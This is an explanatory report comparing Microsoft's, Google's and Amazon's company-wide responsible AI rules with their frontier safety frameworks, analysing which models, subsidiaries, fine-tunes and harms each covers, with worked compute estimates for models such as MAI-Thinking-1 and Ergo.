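# Company-wide responsible AI rules and frontier safety frameworks in large technology companies

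## Two sets of AI rules inside one company

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop artificial intelligence, build it into their own products and sell it to other organisations. Each governs this work with two sets of rules. Company-wide rules are the principles, standards and review programmes that apply to all of a company's AI work, from speech recognisers to chatbots. A frontier framework is a published policy under which a company tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and uses the results to decide which safeguards to apply. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, though each company sets its own threshold.

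The company-wide rules came first, when an AI system was usually one model with one purpose. The pressing questions then were whether the system treated people fairly, whether anyone could explain its output, and who was responsible for its mistakes. Frontier frameworks appeared from 2023 onwards, once a single model could do many things, some of them dangerous if misused.

### Company-wide rules

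Microsoft starts from six principles, listed on the web page of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are so broad that they give product teams little to act on, so Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Standard to make them more specific. In the preface to version 2, Microsoft said that laws and norms had not caught up with AI and that its product teams "needed concrete and actionable guidance".

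Version 2 breaks the principles into goals and each goal into numbered requirements. To meet the first goal, a team fills in an Impact Assessment early in a system's development and gets approval before development starts. It reviews the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. For the first fairness goal, the team identifies demographic groups that might get worse service, documents any minimum performance target and the largest gap between groups it will tolerate, tests the system against these targets, and tells customers about the gaps that remain.

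Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) dates the first version of the Standard to 2019 and the update that became the public version 2 to 2022. In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on newer features, such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. It then "re-engineered" the whole Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. Lagonsin (2026) reported on the new version on 7 September 2026 in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*.

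The new design separates Microsoft's duties as a developer of AI from its duties when it deploys other companies' AI applications. It also sorts the developer's duties by layer: models, the platform services on which customers build, and finished applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply in particular cases and can change faster. These cases include frontier models, agents, and conversations in which a user might become emotionally attached to the system.

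Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2025. The detailed rules are in policies under these principles. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes content safety policies and a Prohibited Use Policy, which cover subjects including child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. The same passage describes the Frontier Safety Framework as a way to manage "more nascent risks posed by frontier AI models".

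Amazon organises its responsible AI programme around eight headings, which it calls dimensions in some places and priorities in others. Amazon gives each of them a line of definition:

- **Fairness:** how AI affects different groups and society at large.
- **Explainability:** understanding and evaluating what a system produces.
- **Privacy and security:** obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly.
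- **Safety:** preventing harmful output and misuse.
- **Controllability:** having the means to monitor and steer a system's behaviour.
- **Veracity and robustness:** correct output, even from unexpected or hostile input.
- **Governance:** good practice along the whole supply chain, from technology provider to consumer application.
- **Transparency:** letting people and companies make informed choices about using a system.

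Amazon's page has no start date for the programme and no numbered requirements like those in Microsoft's Standard. Amazon says it has more than 70 "responsible AI offerings, tools, and mechanisms", some for its own teams and some for customers.

### How a frontier framework works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier framework in 2023, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones later that year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, says companies with broad risk policies wanted a second layer because conventional methods may not be adequate for a few risks. These risks share four features: the model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be too sudden or too permanent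 for anyone to correct.

A nuclear engineer can estimate risk from past component failures, but an AI developer has to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown. Frontier frameworks therefore use "if-then" rules. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The process has four basic steps: set a threshold, test the model, apply safeguards and decide whether to go further.

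A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous level of ability. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one for each kind of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if its interactive instruction would enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, and that help goes materially beyond what public research and existing tools offer. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) instead rates a model low, medium, high or critical for an ability, with extra review and safeguards beginning at high. Google sets Critical Capability Levels for severe harm, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels to identify significant risks at a lower level of ability.

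Microsoft then tests the model in up to two rounds. The first, the leading indicator assessment, is an inexpensive screen that uses general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft runs it during pre-training (the long first stage of training), when pre-training ends, after later refinement, and again before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a deeper capability assessment. The testers try to draw out the most the model can do, for instance by training it further on the dangerous task or connecting it to tools, because a weak result would prove little if they hadn't tried hard to get a better one.

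Amazon combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It also lists uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold meant to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer analysis and a response plan.

The safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching for abuse, or releasing it to a small group first. Microsoft and Amazon both test the model again after adding safeguards.

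Finally, senior people decide on the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Microsoft requires this risk to be low or medium, and promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon's promise covers only deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists eight with conditions for halting development, including those of Microsoft and Google DeepMind but not Amazon's.

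Applying these if-then rules takes judgment, because the thresholds use words such as "material" and "meaningful" and the final decision also depends on what the model is compared with. A company can use a fixed historical standard, or it can consider only how much risk its model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both. A fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and a moving one invites "risk creep", in which each release makes the next look acceptable. All three companies make some use of the second approach. Google, for example, may consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk.

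### From the Seoul commitments to the current versions

Government involvement turned a practice of a few AI labs into an industry expectation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that included publishing a frontier safety framework. Four more companies joined later. Microsoft traces its framework to these commitments, and Amazon presents its own as consistent with them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, dates version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit.

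The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so several came out that month. These included version 2.0 of Google's framework, issued on 4 February, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

Google has since published version 3.0, on 22 September 2025, and version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 added the tracked levels and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous ability. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list five months later. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used version 3.1's terms, assessing a new model against both critical and tracked levels.

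Microsoft revised its framework once, in February 2026, and its transparency report from later that year still links to that edition. Microsoft says it was responding to rules introduced after Seoul, citing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in California and New York. It aligned the framework's scope with these rules and added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its list of abilities. However, Microsoft describes the changes as greater transparency rather than a shift in operational policy.

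It is harder to tell whether Amazon has revised its framework, because the main text has no date or version number. The company commits to revisiting the framework at least once a year, but the latest date anyone can confidently give it is February 2025.

### Who makes the models and who uses them

All three companies divide their AI work among several units. Microsoft AI trains the MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1, which handles reasoning and general tasks, and the image generator MAI-Image-2. Microsoft Research produced Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer. Other parts of Microsoft distribute the models or use them in products. Foundry, its developer platform, offers MAI-Image-2 to customers, and Bing Image Creator uses it to make pictures for the public. Microsoft's applications, including its Copilot products, may also combine its own models with models from other companies.

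Google has a simpler supply chain for its models. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and the rest of the company uses them. Rijo notes that the same models generate advertising copy in Google's ad products and answers in Google Search. Google Cloud sells outside developers and businesses access to the models.

Amazon develops models in its cloud subsidiary, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and in a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broadly human-level abilities. It does so partly to power its voice assistant Alexa, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI. Amazon sells its Nova models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, and assesses them under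 its frontier framework.

That line-up is changing. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). A month later Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family to concentrate on a single frontier model, according to Constantin (2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). In early December AWS unveiled Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*).

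The table sets the six instruments side by side. "Owner" means the office, unit or programme that looks after the rules.

| Company | Company-wide rules | Frontier framework | Owner | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six AI principles and the Responsible AI Standard | Frontier Governance Framework | Chief Responsible AI Officer and the Office of Responsible AI | Standard: 2026. Framework: February 2026 |
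| Google | AI Principles, with policies beneath them | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Google for the Principles, Google DeepMind for the framework | Principles: 2025. Framework: 17 April 2026 |
| Amazon | Responsible AI programme with eight dimensions | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program | Programme: undated. Framework: February 2025 |

Microsoft describes its frontier framework as "integrated with Microsoft's broader AI governance program", and the rebuilt Standard includes requirements meant to lead teams to the framework's expectations. Google writes that its framework "complements Google's suite of AI responsibility and safety practices", which also address other risks. Amazon writes that its framework "will be incorporated into the Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program".

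## Which models and business units each set of rules covers

The company-wide rules cover all of a company's AI work, so questions of scope are mostly about the frontier framework. The scope wording in Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks doesn't suggest that they bind only the lab that trains the biggest models. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, which METR lists under the companies' own names, are company-wide documents limited by type of model. METR credits Google's framework to Google DeepMind, which publishes it, but the definitions in it refer to Google as a whole. Coverage therefore depends less on which unit trained a model than on the model's ability, where the company releases it and, at Microsoft, how much computing went into it.

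### Microsoft's triggers

Microsoft's scope wording refers to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" and to first-party development, meaning its own models rather than a supplier's. It names no business unit, so a large enough model would count whether it came from Microsoft AI, Microsoft Research or a product division.

It is less certain whether the framework covers subsidiaries, because it doesn't define "Microsoft" or mention companies Microsoft owns, such as GitHub and LinkedIn. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) suggests a broad reading. It lists the developer of MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model from Microsoft AI, as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, an Irish subsidiary. If "Microsoft" meant only the American parent company, the framework might not cover a model built by Microsoft's own lab.

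Microsoft applies the leading indicator assessment, its framework's first screen, to two groups of models. Under the February 2026 edition, it assesses any model covered by the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also assesses existing models that have been heavily fine-tuned, or trained further.

The laws set their thresholds mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while the California and New York thresholds are 10^26. A Microsoft model on sale in Europe is therefore subject to the EU's lower threshold.

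The February 2025 edition used different criteria, under which Microsoft assessed any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, plus any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. A footnote defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general skill, or better-than-frontier results in most of the skills on Microsoft's list. The 2026 edition still uses the term but no longer defines it.

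Two invented models show how far the boundary moved:

- **A large but unremarkable model.** It takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and nobody at Microsoft expects it to lead the field. The 2025 rules would have left it out. The 2026 rules include it if Microsoft offers it in the EU.
- **A smaller model with a record result.** It takes 8 × 10^24 operations, and its team expects a large jump in scientific reasoning. The 2025 rules would have included it. The 2026 rules leave it out, unless the European Commission uses its power to designate a model below the line.

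Outsiders can check the new trigger more easily, because a count of operations leaves less room for opinion than a team's expectations. Legislators now set the thresholds, so if they raise one, Microsoft's framework will cover fewer models even if Microsoft doesn't change the text. Compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability, and Microsoft called the correlation imperfect in 2025.

When a model is released outside the EU first, it can also be unclear when Microsoft's rules begin to cover it. According to the data summary, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June 2026 and placed it on the EU market on 12 August. A model with the same timetable that used 2 × 10^25 operations would have been below the American thresholds and not yet on the EU market for ten weeks. Microsoft doesn't say whether it treats such a model as in scope from its first release or only once it reaches the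 EU.

### How much fine-tuning counts

Microsoft runs the assessment when it fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. Take another developer's model that needed 6 × 10^24 operations, so that the line falls at 2 × 10^24:

- If Microsoft fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the assessment is compulsory.
- If Microsoft fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^23 operations, the trigger does not apply.

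Developers often keep their compute figures private. When Microsoft doesn't know the figure for another company's model, it uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That default would also let the larger of these two fine-tunes through, even though the model and the work would be the same. The default is stricter than the ordinary rule for a very large base model. If the base model's compute were 10^26, the ordinary threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25, ten times the default.

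A third of the original training compute is a lot for fine-tuning. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (fragments of words) it processes. Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, so a fine-tune of it would have to process more than 10 trillion to cross the threshold, which is closer to retraining the model than adapting it. Someone could weaken a model's refusals, or teach it one dangerous skill, with far fewer tokens.

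Once a model has had a deeper capability assessment, Microsoft repeats it if the deployed model's risk changes materially. Its examples of such changes include significant fine-tuning and giving users the ability to fine-tune. This rule covers only models that were risky enough to reach the first deeper assessment.

The compute trigger also applies only to fine-tuning by Microsoft itself. Microsoft AI says in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, its announcement of seven new models, that developers will be able to tune a model's weights themselves. Customers who do so don't set off the trigger, however much compute they use.

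### Where MAI-Thinking-1 falls

MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful test because Microsoft AI has published enough to estimate its training compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report, gives the model about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Only about 35 billion are active for any one token, because the model sends each token through a small selection of its specialised parts. (The precise figure is 34.7 billion.)

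A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The model's pre-training compute is an estimated 63 percent of the EU threshold and about 6 percent of the American one. Microsoft AI then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens in a middle stage, which brings the total to about 7.0 × 10^24 floating-point operations by the same formula.

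After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, with runs of thousands of steps, before combining them. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so this stage would have had to add about 3 × 10^24 operations, a little over 40 percent of everything before it, to bring the total to the 10^25 threshold. That is a lot, but reinforcement learning can take a substantial share of a reasoning model's compute. MAI-Thinking-1 is probably outside the framework, but by a smaller margin than the pre-training figure suggests. Its EU data summary doesn't settle the question, because the AI Act requires one for general-purpose models both above and below that threshold.

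Microsoft could have run the leading indicator assessment anyway, but it doesn't report having done so. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), and its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* don't mention the assessment. The model card refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations, and that report's account of independent red teaming describes structured tests of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope for this release".

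Those structured tests resemble Microsoft's deeper assessment more than its first screen, so Microsoft may still have run the screen despite the remark. But Microsoft promises to publish the risk classification of models that go through the framework, and the model card doesn't include one. Microsoft most likely considered the model outside the framework's scope.

In Microsoft AI's other safety testing, its own red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 categories of its content policy, and Microsoft's central AI Red Team tested the model separately. The company also measured how often the model gave unsafe answers about weapons and cyberattacks. These tests show how well the model's refusals hold up, whereas an assessment under a frontier framework has to establish what the model could do for someone who got past them.

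Some published results are similar to those the first screen would use. Microsoft accepts only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent. That rules out the AIME mathematics competition, where MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97 percent on the 2025 questions. SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, would have qualified, since the best result in Microsoft AI's comparison was 58.6 percent. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8 percent on it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 percent.

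A model that is probably below every legal threshold came within a point of a leading lab's model on one demanding test. It did much worse on another, Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 46.0 percent against 65.4. Microsoft AI says that the model "does not lead the field". The 2025 wording would probably not have covered it either, because it required a jump beyond the frontier and the model at best matched it.

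Microsoft's company-wide rules cover MAI-Thinking-1. On the model's product catalogue page, Microsoft warns customers not to use it as the sole basis for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. Microsoft also says it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or technical controls.

Small models from research units are even further below the compute threshold. If Microsoft Research's Fara-7B has 7 billion parameters, as its name suggests, it would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, eight times the pre-training data of MAI-Thinking-1. Fara-7B can operate a computer, and the company-wide rules cover the safety questions this raises.

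### Google's moving frontier

In the glossary to version 3.1 of its frontier safety framework, Google defines a frontier model as a general model that is trained on a large data set, can do a wide range of tasks and has "high-impact capabilities". Its general abilities in reasoning and acting as an agent must also "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google does not use a compute figure.

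The definition is based on a comparison with Google's own models rather than the industry's. The advantage is that Google's best general model should qualify even if competitors are well ahead, and no new training method can make the definition obsolete. It also doesn't matter which team trained the model, so a general model from Google Research or Google Cloud that came close to the best Gemini model would count as well.

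The drawback is that the threshold for coverage rises whenever Google improves its best model. Suppose a future Gemini model reaches a critical level for cyberattacks and Google applies strong safeguards. Two years later, a small, cheap Google model, trained separately, has the same ability, but the leading Gemini model is by then far ahead. The definition leaves out the small model because it isn't near Google's frontier, even though it is as dangerous as the earlier model was.

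Google may run a material capability change assessment on models that are not at the frontier. This lighter check looks at a model's origin, size, type of input and general benchmark scores, and it can lead to a full assessment. Google sets no score or event that makes the check compulsory.

Specialised models fall outside the frontier frameworks for a different reason. A model that only forecasts the weather or predicts the shapes of proteins isn't general, however good it is at its task. This hardly matters for weather models, but it could matter in biology, because a narrow design tool might help with dangerous work even if it can't hold a conversation. Google's AI Principles and the policies under them still apply to its specialised models, and Google says it doesn't reserve its frontier methods for models it considers severely risky.

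Google also handles fine-tuning differently from Microsoft. It treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A Gemini model that the advertising team had adapted would therefore still be a Gemini model under the framework. Before releasing a new version outside the company, Google considers two questions:

- Does the version have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance?
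- Could that improvement undermine Google's reasons for judging the risk acceptable?

If the answer to both questions is yes, Google carries out another full assessment. A short fine-tune that added a dangerous skill could meet this test with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to meet Microsoft's trigger. But the decision depends on Google's judgment, so an outsider can't check it by calculation.

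### Waymo, Isomorphic Labs and the edge of Google

Alphabet owns Google and its sister companies Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Neither the framework's scope clause nor its glossary mentions Waymo or Isomorphic Labs.

Models that Google's sister companies, such as Waymo, build for themselves are almost certainly outside the framework. Driving systems and drug-design models are too specialised, and even a general model from a sister company would not be a "Google model" in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether the AI Principles cover sister companies, since Google issues them in its own name. A sister company may have strict rules of its own, but Google's framework does not guarantee this.

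Coverage is different when a sister company uses a Google model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, which it defines as a release "to entities outside of Google". Internal deployment means release to Google employees only. If these definitions are read literally, giving Waymo's engineers an unreleased Gemini model would be an external deployment, because they work for Waymo rather than Google.

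For misuse risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only when a model is deployed externally. If Google treated Alphabet as one organisation, a sister company could receive a model without those safeguards. If it follows its own definitions, the sister company counts as external and the safeguards apply.

However, Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a private release to a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body accepts the residual risk. A trial with a few dozen Waymo engineers could easily qualify for this exception, but a rollout to all of Isomorphic Labs would be harder to fit within it.

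### Amazon's undefined frontier

Amazon applies its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon". This covers models built by any part of the company, including AWS and the artificial general intelligence unit, but not models that Amazon only hosts or buys. Like Microsoft, Amazon doesn't say whether its framework covers models developed by subsidiaries, such as the robotaxi company Zoox.

Amazon never defines "frontier" in the main text of its framework. It refers to severe risks that arise as models "scale in size and capability", but gives no size, compute figure or benchmark score. Other Amazon documents differ on which models count as frontier. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Nova family as having "frontier intelligence" and says the company uses the framework to classify the risks of Nova models. The technical report on the second-generation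 Nova models describes a range from everyday reasoning up to "frontier-level intelligence", which suggests that only the top of the range is at the frontier.

Nova Premier clearly falls under Amazon's framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "frontier-scale" and as Amazon's most capable multimodal model (one that handles images and video as well as text). Amazon tested it under the framework before declaring it safe for public release. The researchers, who work for Amazon, write that the framework requires an assessment of "every release", but the framework's text covers only new frontier models and major updates that could meaningfully improve a model already in use.

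Amazon has applied its framework more broadly than a strict reading would require. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model whose name places it near the lower end of the range, though the paper describes it as one of the most capable reasoning models in its series. The tests are good evidence that Amazon doesn't reserve the framework for its largest model, but they don't oblige Amazon to test the next Lite model.

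Amazon built Nova Premier partly as a teacher for distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. The small model may pick up some of the large one's dangerous knowledge along with its useful skills. Amazon doesn't say whether a model distilled from a frontier model counts as a frontier model itself.

The second limit in Amazon's framework concerns deployment. Amazon promises that a model over a critical threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without appropriate safeguards, and repeats the point for public release, but elsewhere it says only "deploy". The consistent reading is that Amazon tests frontier models during training, whoever will use them, but withholds only public release, so its own employees could use a model that the framework bars it from selling.

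That matters most for one of Amazon's three thresholds, the ability to automate AI research completely. Such a model would affect a company's own laboratories before any customer had access. Google requires an acceptable level of residual risk before certain high-risk internal uses, including automated AI research, but Amazon has no equivalent requirement.

A limited preview for selected customers is another uncertain case. It gives outsiders access to a model, but a company could argue that an invitation-only service is not public. Amazon doesn't define the term.

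### Is Ergo a frontier model?

Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, clearly meets two of the framework's three conditions: Amazon developed it, and the release is public. Amazon's Frontier Model Research group wrote the announcement, which supports the first condition. On the second, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Amazon Bedrock or download its weights and run it on their own hardware.

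The remaining condition is that Ergo be a frontier model. Amazon (2026) calls it a "frontier open-weights model" in the announcement. The framework doesn't define "frontier model", so Amazon's own description is the best guide, and it puts Ergo in scope. The framework therefore required Amazon to run both of its evaluations, one for dangerous abilities and one for safeguards, before releasing the model. Amazon also had to publish some information about the safety evaluation in connection with the launch, in a service card or similar document.

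Amazon could reply that "frontier" in the announcement meant the best models with downloadable weights, and its results are compatible with that reading. On a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of every open-weight model in the comparison but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, it scored 21.3 against GPT-6 Astra's 67.9. But it beat both of those closed models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, scoring 74.2 against their 71.3 and 71.2.

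Ergo's status would differ under the other companies' definitions. Google compares a model only with others from the same company, so Ergo would very probably qualify. Microsoft's 2025 definition required a significant jump beyond the best existing models, or a lead in most general skills, and these results show neither. Under Microsoft's current rule, Ergo's status would depend on its training compute. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives the size as 1.1 trillion parameters, but estimating the compute also requires the number of active parameters and training tokens.

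Amazon makes no exception for models that customers can download, so Ergo's downloadable weights don't take it out of scope. They do make the missing definition more serious, because Amazon can't recall copies that customers have already downloaded, whereas it can retest or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If Amazon decided after release that Ergo had been a frontier model, some of the framework's safeguards would come too late.

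### Who falls under both sets, one or neither

The table applies the companies' wording as it stands. The last column suggests a short addition or change for each gap.

| Model or unit | Company-wide rules | Frontier framework | Wording that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft model above 10^25 operations, on sale in the EU | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Yes | Probably not, on estimated compute | "We also assess any model that comes close to leading models on our benchmarks." |
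| Microsoft fine-tune below a third of the base model's compute | Yes | Not through the fine-tuning trigger | "We also assess any fine-tune that could materially increase a tracked capability." |
| Customer's fine-tune of a Microsoft model | Only through Microsoft's terms of use | Not through the fine-tuning trigger | "Before we let customers tune a model's weights, we test what tuning could add." |
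| Subsidiaries of Microsoft and Amazon | Not specified in the frameworks | Not specified | "The company's name includes every business it controls." |
| Leading Gemini models | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Weaker or specialised Google models | Yes | Optional check | "We will check any model that could plausibly reach one of our capability levels." |
| Waymo's and Isomorphic Labs' own models | Not named in Google's framework | Almost certainly not | "This framework applies to all companies that Alphabet controls." |
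| Unreleased Gemini model given to an Alphabet company | Yes, for Google | Yes, read literally, unless Google judges the release low-risk | "Release to another Alphabet company is an external deployment." |
| Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite | Yes | Yes, and Amazon tested both | None needed for these two models |
| Ergo | Yes | Yes, by Amazon's own description | "A frontier model is any general model near or above the ability of our best." |
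| Amazon frontier model that only employees use | Yes | Testing, but no bar on use | "We will not deploy such a model inside or outside Amazon without safeguards." |
| Amazon's shopping recommendations and warehouse robots | Yes | No | None needed while the systems remain specialised |

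## Which harms each set of rules covers

Microsoft, Google and Amazon largely agree on which dangers belong in a frontier framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that includes weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. All three companies cover these in some form, and only Microsoft and Google add manipulation and loss of human control. The companies leave all other harms to their company-wide rules.

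| Harm | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Frontier framework, four levels | Frontier framework, one critical and one tracked level | Frontier framework, one threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Frontier framework, four levels | Frontier framework, one critical level | Frontier framework, one threshold |
| Automated AI research | Frontier framework, four levels for "advanced autonomy" | Frontier framework, two critical levels | Frontier framework, one threshold |
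| Loss of human control | Frontier framework, no levels yet | Frontier framework, one tracked level | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Frontier framework, no levels yet | Frontier framework, one exploratory critical level | No threshold |
| Unfairness, loss of privacy, harm to children, emotional dependence, unreliable output | Company-wide rules | Company-wide rules | Company-wide rules |

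Even where the companies list the same danger, they set different thresholds for it. Amazon's weapons threshold concerns help for non-experts, so a model that helped only experts, by making a novel weapon possible, would reach Microsoft's high level but not Amazon's threshold. For AI research, Amazon's threshold is a model that can completely replace human researchers. Google has an earlier level for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and Microsoft requires further review once a model can do several days' worth of general work on its own.

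The company-wide rules vary more in the harms they cover. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial harm (damage to mental health or relationships). Amazon's eight dimensions of responsible AI include fairness, privacy and correct output. Harm to children and emotional dependence aren't listed separately and would have to come under the broad dimension of safety.

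### Microsoft's four risk levels

Microsoft rates a model separately for each dangerous ability, and its levels for cyberattacks show how the scheme works.

| Level | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gather public information about threats, but not meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Company-wide requirements |
| Medium | Help an unskilled person with phishing and similar low-level attacks by partly automating tasks such as planning, but not carrying out the attack | Company-wide requirements |
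| High | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown software flaws | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Give an unskilled person meaningful help to exploit major flaws, or enable well-funded experts to use new methods against hardened targets | Further review and safeguards |

Microsoft allows the release of models at the lower two levels "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements", meaning its company-wide rules. Under the frontier framework, these models still get basic protection against theft, and Microsoft screens them again at least every six months. But the company-wide rules determine the protections against misuse. If those rules don't stop a customer from using a medium-rated model to plan phishing attacks, the frontier framework provides no further safeguard.

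The company-wide rules also have to cover the risk that remains in more dangerous models, because Microsoft may release a model once safeguards have lowered its rating from high to medium.

The descriptions of medium and high also leave a gap between them. Suppose a model could run a whole phishing campaign, from choosing the victims to collecting their passwords, but couldn't help anyone damage a power grid. It would exceed the medium description, which excludes carrying out an attack, but stealing from individuals is hardly the "highly disruptive or destructive" attack required for high. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, so its assessors would have to decide which level applies.

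If they chose medium, the fraud would fall under the company-wide programme, where Microsoft already does most of its work on fraud. Its transparency report lists scams as a growing form of AI misuse and describes responses such as fraud-prevention training for older people. Microsoft also named cyber misuse as one of the main risks of MAI-Thinking-1, a model that is probably outside the frontier framework. So the company-wide rules cover moderate cyber risks, but Microsoft has not published a level of risk at which they require it to hold a model back.

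Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list in February 2026 but didn't describe any levels for them. It said it was still researching how to test for these abilities before release and how much risk to accept. Until it finishes, its assessors have no description of what would make a model's rating high, so they have no clear trigger for further review. Microsoft's general promise to pause over a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate still applies, but someone would have to recognise the risk without a threshold.

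### Google's tracked levels

Google had a similar problem below its critical levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions of these levels to identify the threats that deserved "the most rigorous governance". It applied some safeguards earlier, as part of normal development, but the framework's formal requirements depended mainly on a model reaching a critical level.

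In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google assesses the residual risk and must find it acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made a severe risk acceptable.

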